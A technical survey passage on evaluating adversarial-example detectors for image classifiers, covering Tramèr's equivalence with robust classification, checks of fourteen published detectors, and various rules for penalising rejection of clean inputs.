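Theorem 5 shows the reverse, that a classifier with robust risk β at ε/2 can be turned into a detector whose clean risk and robust risk with detection at ε are both at most β. The detector runs the classifier on x̂ and searches for an input within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

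Suppose the classifier is robust on a clean input x at ε/2. It then labels every input within ε/2 of x correctly, so the detector accepts x and labels it correctly. Now suppose the detector also accepts some x̂ within ε of x and gives it a wrong label. Since it accepted x̂, the classifier must give that same wrong label to every input within ε/2 of x̂. But the point halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier would mislabel an input within ε/2 of x, which contradicts the assumption.

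In the one-dimensional example, a classifier outputs A below 0.5 and B from 0.5 upwards. With ε/2 = 0.2, the resulting detector rejects the numbers between 0.3 and 0.7. An attacker who starts at 0 and moves up to 0.4 gets either A or a rejection.

Tramèr states the theorem for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a halfway point, which does not always exist. If distance is the number of flipped bits and the budget is one flip, no other input lies within half a flip. The detector then never finds a differently labelled neighbour, so it never rejects, and it can be wrong after a single flip even if the classifier labels every clean input correctly. This problem does not arise with ordinary pixel budgets. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) adapts the construction and explicitly requires that the set of permitted changes can be divided into smaller steps.

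Unlike Theorem 4, Theorem 5 does not preserve clean accuracy. Its detector rejects any clean input that has a nearby input the classifier labels differently, so clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. Theorem 5 would turn the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues into a detector for attacks of size 16/255, but clean accuracy would fall from 87.3% to at most 45.8%, the network's measured robust accuracy at 8/255.

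A practical version of this detector replaces the exhaustive search with a mathematical proof. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, train networks so that a program can often prove that no change within the budget alters the label. The system can then reject any input for which the proof fails. Wong and Kolter guarantee that this catches every adversarial example, but acknowledge that it may also flag unaltered inputs. The proof can fail even when no change within the budget alters the label, so this version rejects more clean inputs than Theorem 5 requires.

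### Limits of the equivalence

Nobody could run the classifier from Theorem 4 on real photographs. For a detector that is robust at 8/255, the classifier has to search all inputs within 4/255 of the photograph, which is as impractical as searching for the worst possible attack.

Tramèr therefore uses the theorem only as a sanity check on published claims. How convincing this check is depends on whether a very robust but very slow classifier would be surprising. He argues that it would, because a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robustness. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for one artificial problem, a more robust classifier needs more training data however much computation is available. They also found that adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, so the difficulty is generalising to new pictures. The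 classifier in Theorem 4 needs no more training data than the detector, since it does all its additional computation after the input arrives. But Tramèr admits that he doesn't know whether this additional computation could make a classifier much more robust.

A recent result makes Tramèr's assumption less safe in general. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025, revised October 2026), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss prove that a defence that computes after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. The result concerns generative tasks, where many different outputs can be correct, and relies on several cryptographic assumptions. An earlier version of this work, Gluch and Goldwasser's *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025), shows that detecting an attack and answering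 correctly despite it are equivalent for classification, but that in at least one generative task a defence can answer correctly without being able to detect the attack. Tramèr's assumption therefore remains plausible for photo classifiers, though unproved.

The theorem also does not cover patch attacks, such as a sticker on a stop sign. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and distances under this measure do not add as the proof requires. Suppose an attacker changes a small square in the top left corner of a photograph, and the classifier's search then changes a small square in the bottom right. Each change is one small patch, but a single patch covering both corners would have to be almost as large as the photograph. The detector's guarantee covers only patches up to twice the original size, so it does not apply to this picture.

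Where the theorem applies, impossibility results for classifiers also carry over to detectors. In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain tasks, any classifier with low clean risk must have high robust risk at some budget ε. Any detector with equally low clean risk must then have high robust risk with detection at 2ε, since Theorem 4 could otherwise be used to convert it into a classifier that the 2019 result rules out. (Tramèr's text has ε/2 here, but the theorem gives 2ε.) Results showing only that a robust classifier takes too long to learn or run do not carry over, because the classifier in the theorem may be arbitrarily slow.

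### Checking fourteen published detectors

Theorem 4 gives a way to test whether a detector's claimed results are believable. One can compare the robust accuracy a paper reports with detection at ε to the best published robust accuracy of any classifier at ε/2. If the paper's figure is much higher, either the paper contains a breakthrough in robust classification that it doesn't mention, or the claim is wrong.

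Tramèr did this for 14 detectors tested on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. He chose them partly because their results were easy to convert into a limit on robust risk with detection, so they are not a random sample. Some papers reported a similar risk directly. For the others, he added the three error rates described above to get an upper limit.

At the moderate setting of the example network, the false rejection rate is 0.08, the share of attacks missed is 0.30, and the test error of the underlying network without rejection is 0.05. The sum is 0.43, which exceeds the true risk of 0.37 by 0.06 because some images are counted twice. The network's 50 test errors are already included in the other two terms, since 30 of those images are rejected and the other 20 are attackable. Another 10 images are both rejected and attackable. Because the bound overstates the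 risk, it understates a detector's claimed robustness, so Tramèr's comparison favours the detectors.

An AUC score alone gives no useful limit, so he left out detectors whose papers reported nothing else. Suppose a paper reports an AUC of 0.90. Depending on the shape of the curve, the lowest possible sum of the false rejection and missed attack rates could be anywhere from 0.10 to about 0.45. With a test error of 5%, the guaranteed robust accuracy could then be anywhere from 50% to 85%, which is too wide a range for the comparison.

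For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier much more robust than the best at the time. The total was 10 of 13 in an earlier version of the paper, Tramèr's 2021 workshop version, and 11 of 13 in a revision, Tramèr (2021), which also predates the current version.

A CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues (2019) is a typical case. Its budget ε is measured in ℓ2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. At ε = 2.9, an attacker who spreads the changes evenly can alter every value by about 13 of the 255 steps. The reported results imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75%, so by Theorem 4 there is a slow classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 75% at ε = 1.45. The best classifier known at the time had a robust accuracy of 30% at that budget.

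Raghuram and colleagues (2021) did design attacks against their own detector. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 4, it missed at most 19% of attacks and rejected at most 20% of clean pictures, and the classifier's test error was 5%. These figures add up to 44%, which implies a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. The best classifier had a robust accuracy of only 10% at half that budget. Their MNIST result is even less believable, because the budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could often replace the picture with another digit, and no detector could recognise the result as an attack.

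The detectors by Roth and colleagues (2019) and Jha and colleagues (2019) were the two exceptions. The table compares their results with those of four other detectors, by Miller, Raghuram, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017), and Yu and colleagues (2019).

| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (ℓ2) | at least 56% | 10% |
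| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 76% | 30% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (ℓ2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 26/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 7% | 5% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 (ℓ∞) | at least 30% | 55% |

The case against Yu's detector is weak, because its claim exceeds the best classifier by only two points. Passing the check means only that a detector's claim would not imply a breakthrough in classification, which is not evidence that the detector works.

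Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, which try to fool the classifier and ignore the detector. Tramèr treated these results as estimates of the worst case because the papers concluded from them that their detectors were robust in general. By the time he wrote, several of the detectors had failed against attacks designed for them. He compared the situation to a warning sign of a false mathematical proof suggested by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: the method "seems to yield something much stronger and maybe even false", and its authors never discuss this.

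### Detectors with mathematical guarantees

Tramèr also compared certified defences, whose robustness figures are proven, so stronger attacks cannot overturn them. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) built a certified detector for CIFAR-10. They did so because stronger attacks had broken most earlier detectors, even though detection seemed intuitively easier to them than robust classification.

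Their network computes one score for each label and another for "abstain". Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, explain how to verify such a network. Let z be the scores, y the true label and a the abstain output. An attacker cannot cause the wrong label k if

> min [ max( z_y(x̂) − z_k(x̂), z_a(x̂) − z_k(x̂) ) ] ≥ 0, with the minimum over every x̂ within the budget.

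In words, either the true label or "abstain" always scores at least as high as k. A program can check this without trying every x̂. It replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker can reach, such as 112 to 128, and works out the range of every intermediate result, ending with the final scores. These ranges are often too wide, so the check can fail on a safe input.

A network that always abstains passes this check on every picture, so training has to discourage constant abstaining. Sheikholeslami and colleagues use a training loss with three terms. One measures worst-case error but treats abstaining as correct, so a network could minimise it by always abstaining. The other two measure ordinary error on clean pictures and worst-case error without the abstain option, and both penalise a network that always abstains.

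The certified results fit Tramèr's theorems closely. The best certified classifier he considered, by Zhang and colleagues (2020), had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, so Theorem 5 implies that a slow detector exists with 39% at 8/255. The detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, which is fast, reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255.

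This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Tramèr points out, more computing power certainly helps certification. Any robust classifier could be certified by checking every input within the perturbation budget, so a certified detector that did much better than the theorems suggest would not be especially surprising. Baharlouei and colleagues improved on detectors with a single abstain output, raising verified accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and more than 2% on MNIST. They gave the network several abstain outputs, because one might not capture every kind of altered image, and added a training term to stop the network from using only a few of them.

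### Detectors since the 2022 check

Robust classification has improved since Tramèr's comparison, though slowly. In April 2026, the best network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The best network from 2021 has a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for another network comes from RobustBench's standard attacks, and an attack adapted to that network reduced it to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports 74.97% under the standard attacks and a clean accuracy of 95.76% for a network that is not on the RobustBench list.

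These figures set a minimum for detectors, because a classifier that never rejects is also a detector. Adding a reject option at 8/255 is therefore worthwhile only if it raises robust accuracy with detection above about 74%. No later detector appears to have exceeded that figure and then withstood a strong attack by outside researchers at a stated false rejection rate.

*Learning to Verify* is one of two recent papers that attacked their own detectors. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Tramèr's sum adds the detector's false rejections (5.6%), its missed attacks (57.2%) and the classifier's test error (7.0%) to get about 70%, which gives a robust accuracy with detection of about 30%. The true figure may be lower, because each attack aimed for a wrong label chosen in advance, whereas a real attacker could try all nine. The detector also missed 95.6% of attacks limited to an ℓ2 distance of 3.0, a type it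 had not seen in training.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. The researchers attacked it with full knowledge of the classifier and the detector, varying the attack's emphasis on avoiding detection. At a false rejection rate of 5%, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of 20.7% to 23.4%.

Adding a rejection threshold to a robust classifier doesn't reliably help either. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested this with a range of adversarial training methods. Several methods made networks harder to fool but worse at ranking their answers by uncertainty. Attacks that still succeeded then produced confident mistakes, which a threshold does not reject. Sournac and colleagues propose a training method that also limits how much an attack can change the network's confidence, and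 report that it improves both robustness and the ranking.

Palumbo and colleagues obtained a better result by changing the problem. Their system receives the test pictures, which may already have been attacked, and uses them without their labels to adapt its model. Tramèr's equivalence concerns detectors that stay fixed during an attack, so it does not directly limit this approach. Palumbo and colleagues also count rejecting a clean input as an error. They report a robust accuracy with rejection of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, against both existing attacks and one they designed for their system. The best ordinary classifier they cited in 2023 had 66.6%, but by 2026 the best classifier on RobustBench nearly matched their result without rejecting inputs or having access to the test pictures in advance.

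## Other ways to charge for rejecting clean inputs

Under Tramèr's definition, a detector fails on every clean input it rejects. An evaluator can also penalise rejection by taking a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, requiring a minimum accuracy on clean inputs, fixing the threshold before any attack begins, or counting only rejections of inputs that came from the ordinary data. The best of the example network's four settings depends on the rule, and each rule still leaves some rejections unpenalised.

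### A weighted sum of errors

Laidlaw and Feizi propose minimising

> clean risk + λ × attack error,

where λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. It acts as an exchange rate: the number of correct clean labels the designer would give up to protect one more input from attack. Going from moderate to strict loses 300 correct labels and removes 200 attackable images, so strict is the better choice only if λ is above 300/200, or 1.5.

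| λ | Accept-all | Moderate | Strict | Reject-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.11** | 0.13 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.65 | **0.40** | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.85 | 1.00 | **0.70** | 1.00 |
| 10 | 6.05 | 3.10 | 1.40 | **1.00** |

Accept-all has the lowest score for any λ below 0.17, moderate from there up to 1.5, strict up to 6, and reject-all above 6. Reject-all always scores exactly 1, because it fails on every clean input and no attack on it succeeds. Any detector with nonzero attack error therefore scores worse than reject-all once λ exceeds the detector's clean accuracy divided by its attack error. The weighted sum penalises rejecting clean inputs, but reject-all can still win if λ is high enough. This is awkward because Laidlaw and Feizi suggest a high λ for safety-critical uses where abstaining does little harm.

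A system that rejects every input can score better than an ordinary classifier even at λ = 1, where the sum equals the upper limit on robust risk with detection. One ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* mislabelled 8.3% of clean images, and attacks succeeded on every image. Its sum is 1.083, which is worse than rejecting everything. Tramèr's measure gives both systems the worst possible score, 1.

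The difference arises because the sum counts each mislabelled clean picture twice. A confident mistake on a clean picture adds 1 + λ to the sum, while a rejection adds only 1 if no attack near that picture succeeds. Tramèr's measure treats the two as equally bad, which seems wrong for something like a diagnostic model.

### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

Laidlaw and Feizi also work out the trade-off for a simple detector. They start with a classifier that never rejects and define the margin of an input as its distance to the nearest point where the classifier's label changes. Their detector rejects every input whose margin is at most γ*, so it rejects a strip of inputs on each side of every boundary between labels.

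To state the result, give each clean input a signed margin, which is positive if the classifier labels the input correctly and negative if it doesn't. Let F(m) be the share of clean inputs whose signed margin is below m. Then

> clean risk = F(γ*), and attack error ≤ F(ε − γ*).

Suppose the budget is 8 steps and γ* is 3. The detector accepts a correctly labelled image 4 steps from the boundary, but an attacker may be able to cross the boundary in 4 steps and use the other 4 to get past the strip on the far side. If the image is 6 steps from the boundary, the attacker has at most 2 steps left after crossing, so the result is still inside the strip and the detector rejects it. Widening the strip by one step protects images one step closer to the boundary, but also makes the detector reject clean images one step further away. If γ* is half the budget, this is the detector Tramèr later used for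 his Theorem 5.

Nobody can compute the exact margin for a neural network, so the practical version attacks each image and rejects it if the attack changes its predicted label within γ*. Laidlaw and Feizi tested this on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| γ* | Clean: correct | Clean: wrong | Clean: rejected | Attack error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 22.9% | 0% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 7.0% | 30.1% | 29.2% |
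| 8/255 | 49.7% | 2.6% | 47.7% | 11.7% |

These figures agree well with the theorem. When γ* equals the budget, the detector's clean risk should equal the original classifier's robust risk, and the measured values are 50.3% and 50.9%. The attack error should be at most the original classifier's clean error of 22.9%, and it is about half that.

At λ = 1, the widest strip in the table has the best weighted sum, and it rejects nearly half of the clean pictures. When λ is above about 4.2, rejecting everything scores better than any of the three strips.

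Laidlaw and Feizi then trained networks with an extra "abstain" output to minimise the sum directly. Training can't work with 0-or-1 counts, so they replaced the counts with smooth losses, and λ no longer worked as an exchange rate between the two kinds of error. With λ = 1, one version of the loss produced a network that correctly labelled 68.1% of clean pictures and had an attack error of 35.8%, while another version gave 52.8% and 12.1%. Readers can therefore tell little from λ about how often a trained network rejects, and they need both error rates.

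The smooth loss does heavily penalise a network that always rejects by putting all its probability on "abstain". For a clean picture the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the true label, and this grows without limit as p approaches 0. Such a network would have an infinite loss, whereas the original sum penalises it by only 1 per picture.

### A minimum clean accuracy

Instead of pricing clean failures, an evaluator can cap them. Al Makdah and colleagues study this version for problems with two labels and a single number as input:

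> minimise attack error, subject to clean risk ≤ ζ.

Al Makdah and colleagues' attacker shifts the distribution of the data, whereas Tramèr's moves each input within a budget. Reject-all has a clean risk of 1, so any cap below 1 excludes it. But Al Makdah and colleagues prove that the best detector always has a clean risk of exactly ζ, the cap, because rejecting more inputs keeps lowering the attack error and carries no penalty until the cap is reached.

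*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that shows why someone might still want a cap. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get the model's full code and weights and may send any picture, with no perturbation budget. An attacker breaks the defence if every human judge agrees that a picture shows a bird and the model answers "bicycle", or the reverse. The first defence to survive 90 days wins half of the prize pool.

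Since a single mistake loses, λ is in effect infinite, and a model that always abstains would win. The proposal therefore sets an entry requirement, which it words in three ways:

- The main text requires 80% accuracy on a private set of clean pictures.
- An appendix allows a model to abstain on at most 20% of that set.
- The list of conditions for entry requires "perfect accuracy on 80% of the eligibility dataset".

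These are different rules. Under the main text's version, wrong answers and abstentions both count against the model. The moderate setting passes with 90% correct and accept-all with 95%, while strict fails with 60% and reject-all with 0%. The limit on abstentions gives the same four results, but it also passes a model that answers "bird" every time. The third wording is ambiguous. It matches the main text if it means that 80% of the answers must be right. It could also mean that a model may abstain on a fifth of the pictures but must get all the others right, in which case the moderate setting fails too, because it mislabels 20 images.

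The looser wording would do little harm in the contest itself, because an attacker could beat the constant "bird" model with any clear photograph of a bicycle. The wording matters more if someone reuses the rule in an evaluation where attackers can make only small changes to pictures the model already labels correctly, because the constant model would then pass the entry test and never lose.

Under any of the three wordings, a model gains nothing by exceeding the minimum. An engineer whose model labels 95% of clean pictures correctly can raise its threshold until the figure drops to 80%, and every extra rejection makes the defence harder to break. The rules also don't limit how often the model abstains on pictures outside the private set. A defender who could recognise the pictures in that set could answer only them and reject everything else, so Brown and colleagues keep the set private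 and reserve the right to run further tests.

### A threshold fixed on clean data

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* removes the designer's freedom to choose the threshold. The method trains a network to become less confident the further an altered picture is from the original, until at the edge of the budget it should give every label the same score. As described above, the threshold τ may reject at most 1% of the clean pictures that the network labels correctly. The researchers choose it on 1,000 test pictures set aside for this, then measure robustness on other pictures, using

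> RErr(τ) = Σ max 1{ f(x̂) ≠ y and c(x̂) ≥ τ } / Σ max 1{ c(x̂) ≥ τ }.

Here c(x̂) is the network's highest score on x̂, both sums run over the test pictures, and each maximum is over all x̂ within the budget. This ratio is 0/0 for a detector that rejects everything.

The penalty for rejecting clean inputs comes mostly from fixing the threshold, as the example network shows. The researchers approximate the denominator by counting a picture if the detector accepts either the clean version or the strongest altered version they found. At the moderate setting, that makes 920 accepted clean images plus 10 rejected ones with a successful attack nearby, so the error is 300/930, or 32%. At the strict setting, it is 100/620, or 16%. If the threshold could be chosen freely, the strict setting would look twice as good as the moderate one, and most of the 395 clean images it rejects would be left out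 of the calculation.

The 1% limit rules out both settings. Without rejection, the network labels 950 clean images correctly, so it may reject at most 9 of them. The moderate setting rejects 50 and the strict setting 350. The network would need a threshold between accept-all and moderate.

*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a looser convention that allows a detector to reject up to 5% of correctly classified examples. That limit is 47 images for the example network, so the moderate setting still narrowly fails. Results under the two conventions are not directly comparable, because the extra allowance can only help a detector catch attacks.

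The extra allowance may not help much in practice. When *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* doubled its limit from 1% to 2%, its network's error on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, fell only from 39.1% to 37.6%. Pang and colleagues found that, under their 5% convention, thresholding an adversarially trained network's confidence raised its accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 57.2%. Accuracy reached 88.8% when they instead used the probability the network gives to the true label, which is unknown in deployment. The main obstacle was therefore the poor confidence signal, which a larger allowance would not have fixed.

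### Why the area under the curve misleads

Pang and colleagues also report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* leaves it out of the main results, but its supplementary tables give it for several versions of the network trained on SVHN, which differ in how quickly confidence falls as an image moves away from the original. The version with the highest AUC, 0.74, had a robust error of 43.0% at the fixed threshold, while the version with the lowest robust error, 32.8%, had an AUC of 0.64. Choosing by AUC would therefore have selected one of the worst versions for actual use.

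The full ROC curve that Carlini and colleagues recommend doesn't have this problem, because a reader can ignore the part where the detector rejects too many clean inputs.

### What a fixed threshold leaves open

The confidence-calibrated network's 39.1% error on SVHN depended heavily on how thoroughly the researchers attacked it. Their best single attack run reached only 23.6%, and they got to 39.1% by combining 84 runs and keeping the worst result for each picture. Against ordinary adversarial training, one run already reached 52.1%, close to the final 56.0%, so a less thorough evaluation would have greatly exaggerated the difference between the two networks. On CIFAR-10 the calibrated network did worse, with 68.4% error compared with 62.7% for ordinary adversarial training.

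The rule also has a loophole. It requires a network to accept only 99% of the clean pictures it labels correctly, so a network that labels few correctly can reject most clean pictures. For example, a network might label 100 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly with high confidence and the other 900 wrongly with low confidence. It must accept 99 of the 100 but may reject all 900. If the pictures it accepts withstand every attack, and it rejects every altered version of the others, its robust error is 0.

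This would show up in the clean error rate before thresholding, which would be 90%, but not in the rate after thresholding, which also leaves out rejected pictures. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* reports both rates. Its SVHN network mislabelled 2.9% of clean pictures before thresholding, compared with 3.4% for ordinary adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't rely on this trick.

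### Charging by where an input came from

All of these rules assume that an attack starts from a clean input, but some dangerous inputs don't. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss abnormalities caused by COVID-19, and spammers disguise explicit images with changes that anyone can see. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give these as reasons to allow completely arbitrary test inputs. In their setting, called PQ learning, labelled training examples come from a distribution P and test examples from any other distribution Q. The learner also sees a batch of unlabelled test examples before deciding which inputs to reject. It succeeds if, with high probability,

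> (share of P rejected) + (share of Q accepted and mislabelled) ≤ η,

where η is a small tolerance chosen in advance. A learner that rejects everything scores 1, because it rejects all of P.

The limit on rejections applies to the training distribution, even though the system will be used on Q, because a learner that knows nothing about where test inputs will come from can't guarantee few rejections without sometimes having to guess. Suppose we want to learn which numbers lie in an unknown interval, and the training examples show that 3 and 5 are inside while 1 and 8 are outside. One boundary could be anywhere between 1 and 3, and the other anywhere between 5 and 8. If every test example falls in those two gaps, the learner has to guess or reject, so a strict limit on rejections would force it to guess.

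Goldwasser and colleagues can still limit test rejections in relation to how unusual the test data are:

> share of Q rejected ≤ share of P rejected + total variation distance between P and Q.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. If 90% of test inputs come from P and the other 10% come from elsewhere, the distance is at most 0.1, so the learner's rejection rate is at most ten percentage points higher on test inputs than on ordinary ones. If P and Q do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the limit does not restrict how many test inputs the learner rejects.

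Seeing the whole test batch matters because an attacker who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit it repeatedly. A detector that judges each input separately would accept every copy. The algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues first trains an ordinary classifier, then searches for another classifier that agrees with it on the training data but often disagrees on the test batch. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search. The search can detect this disagreement on a dense cluster of copies.

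The guarantee requires more data to reach a given error. With n training examples and n test examples, the total error is of order √(d/n), where d measures how rich the set of possible labelling rules is, and no algorithm can do much better in general. When training and test data come from the same distribution, the error is of order d/n. If d = 10 and n = 100,000, the two errors are 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

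We can roughly translate the PQ score to the example network by treating ordinary images as P and the attacker's best altered versions as Q. The score is then the false rejection rate plus the attack error, which gives 0.60 for accept-all, 0.38 for moderate, about 0.50 for strict and 1.00 for reject-all. This is almost the same as robust risk with detection, except that the sum counts an image twice if the network rejects the clean version but accepts and mislabels a nearby altered version.

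The weakness of the PQ rule is that it never penalises rejecting an unfamiliar input, even a clean one. Commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph were very inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because the developers had trained them mostly on light-skinned ones. A PQ learner could avoid these errors without lowering its score by rejecting the people missing from its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using PQ learning in such cases and say that collecting more diverse data is preferable.

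### When attacks are mixed into a stream

A related rule applies when inputs arrive one at a time. In the setting studied by Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, each of T rounds is either natural, with an input drawn from a fixed distribution, or injected, with an input chosen by an adversary. The learner answers +1, −1 or ⊥ and then sees the true label, which is always correct, but never finds out whether the round was natural. Its total error is

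> (wrong labels in all rounds) + (rejections in natural rounds).

Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, explains both halves of this rule. If rejecting natural inputs didn't count as an error, a learner could avoid mistakes by always abstaining. If rejecting injected inputs did count, an adversary could increase the learner's error without limit by injecting more of them. Heinzler also points out that the learner can't calculate its own error, since it is never told which rejections were in natural rounds. The rule is therefore useful for proofs, and for experiments in which the researchers plant the injections themselves, but an operator couldn't use it to monitor a live system.

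A learner that always rejects has an error equal to the number of natural rounds. That error is very high if most rounds are natural, but the adversary decides how many are natural.

Earlier work had shown that a learner that knows the natural distribution can keep its expected error over T rounds to order log T for a fixed class of labelling rules. Without this knowledge, the best algorithms had errors of order √T, and only for some simple classes. Edelman and Goel proved that this gap is unavoidable for at least one very simple class, where every learner that doesn't know the distribution has an expected error of at least order √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the two rates give about 14 and 1,000 errors.

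Their proof uses a tree whose branching points are the inputs. The correct label is +1 on one hidden path from the root and −1 everywhere else. For example, if T = 10,000, the rounds are divided into 100 blocks of 100. Within a block, each input is chosen at random from 100 branches, exactly one of which continues the hidden path. The adversary picks one block at random to be natural and injects the inputs in all the others using the same procedure, so the stream looks identical whichever block is natural.

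If the learner rejects in a given round, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the round was natural and the rejection counts as an error. If it answers −1, there is a 1 in 100 chance that this is the hidden branch and the answer is wrong, unless that branch has already appeared in the block. Nothing learned in one block helps in the next, so over 10,000 rounds these risks add up to an error of order 100, which is √T.

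The always-rejecting learner does surprisingly well here. Only one block is natural, so the learner's error is exactly 100. A learner that answers −1 until it has seen the hidden branch makes about 63 mistakes on average, which is not much better. Penalising rejections on natural rounds makes always rejecting a bad strategy only when there are many natural rounds.

### Choosing a rule

The weighted sum suits an operator who has one system to run and some idea of what failures cost. The operator should set λ from those costs before seeing any results, and should include how often attacks happen, because attack error measures how many inputs an attacker *could* exploit. Suppose one input in a thousand is an attack, and a successful attack costs 100 times as much as a rejected or mislabelled clean input. Then λ is about 0.1, and the best setting for the example network is accept-all. Carlini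 and colleagues make the same point without a formula: if attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors are not very costly, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable. (When the worry is ordinary mistakes and there is no attacker, Chow's older approach puts a cost on each rejection directly.)

A minimum clean accuracy suits a contest or a purchasing decision, where the organiser or buyer needs a clear yes or no and one failure may be decisive. The minimum should be close to the accuracy the buyer wants, since defenders have a strong incentive to let accuracy fall to it. A threshold fixed on clean data is better for comparing defences across papers, provided the papers use the same allowance and report clean accuracy before thresholding. PQ learning is appropriate when unfamiliar inputs matter more than small changes to familiar ones, but someone should check whose inputs are being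 rejected.

Tramèr's requirement is the most convenient for proofs about small changes, because it identifies exactly which clean inputs a detector fails on, which his conversion of detectors into classifiers requires. Like the weighted sum, it does not penalize rejecting an altered input, however small the change. Chen and colleagues instead make the penalty depend on the size of the change.

A paper can also leave the choice to readers by reporting clean accuracy and a full ROC curve. The curve is reliable only if the attack is strong at every threshold. An attack that stops as soon as it gets past one threshold may fail at a slightly higher one, which makes the detector look better there than it is. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* avoids this by searching for the altered picture with the most confident wrong label. If the search succeeds, that picture is the best attack at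 every threshold.

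## Detectors that accept clean inputs and reject almost everything near them

Tramèr's measure never penalises a detector for rejecting an altered input. A detector can therefore get a perfect score by labelling every clean input correctly and returning ⊥ for everything else, including an input that differs from a clean one by one step out of 255 in a single pixel.

### Two imaginary detectors

Suppose that a detector stores the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10 with their labels. If an input is identical to a stored picture, the detector returns the stored label, and otherwise it returns ⊥. On the public test set, its clean risk, attack error and robust risk with detection are all 0, although it has learned nothing about what the classes look like. If an evaluator tests it on 1,000 new photographs that nobody else has seen, it rejects all of them, so its robust risk with detection is 1. The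 definition handles this case correctly because it averages over all ordinary inputs, and a test set that the detector has memorised gives a poor estimate of that average.

The other detector uses digital signatures, and testing it on a private test set doesn't reveal its flaw. A digital signature is a short code that the holder of a secret key computes from a file. Anyone can check that the code matches the file, but without the key nobody can feasibly produce a matching code for a different file. In this example, every camera signs the pictures it takes. The detector rejects any picture without a valid signature and passes the rest to an ordinary classifier that is right 99.5% of the time. It works on new pictures as well as old ones, so it genuinely meets the clean-correctness requirement. An attacker who changes a pixel can't sign the result, so an evaluator would measure a robust risk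 with detection of only 0.5%, whatever the budget. But if the owner of a photograph re-saves it in a compressed format, its pixel values shift slightly and the signature no longer matches, so the detector rejects a picture that looks the same as before.

This example adapts a construction by Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They attach signatures to the inputs of a vulnerable classifier and prove that an attacker with realistic computing power can then cause no more errors than the classifier already makes on clean inputs. An attacker with unlimited computing power could forge signatures by trying every possible code. Tramèr's formula takes the maximum over all altered inputs, including those with forged signatures, so by the letter of the definition this detector can still have a high robust risk. An evaluator who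 runs real attacks would never find the forgeries. (This is also why the example doesn't contradict Theorem 4, which would otherwise turn the detector into a very robust classifier.)

Cryptography may offer a way to handle the re-saved copy. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines signatures that remain valid after small changes to a message, and a "recoverable" kind that lets a program reconstruct the original message from the signature and an altered copy. If pictures had recoverable signatures, the detector could reconstruct the original and label it instead of the copy. A signature that only tolerated small changes would be less useful, because it would also let the attacker's small changes through to the vulnerable classifier.

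### A real network with the same fault

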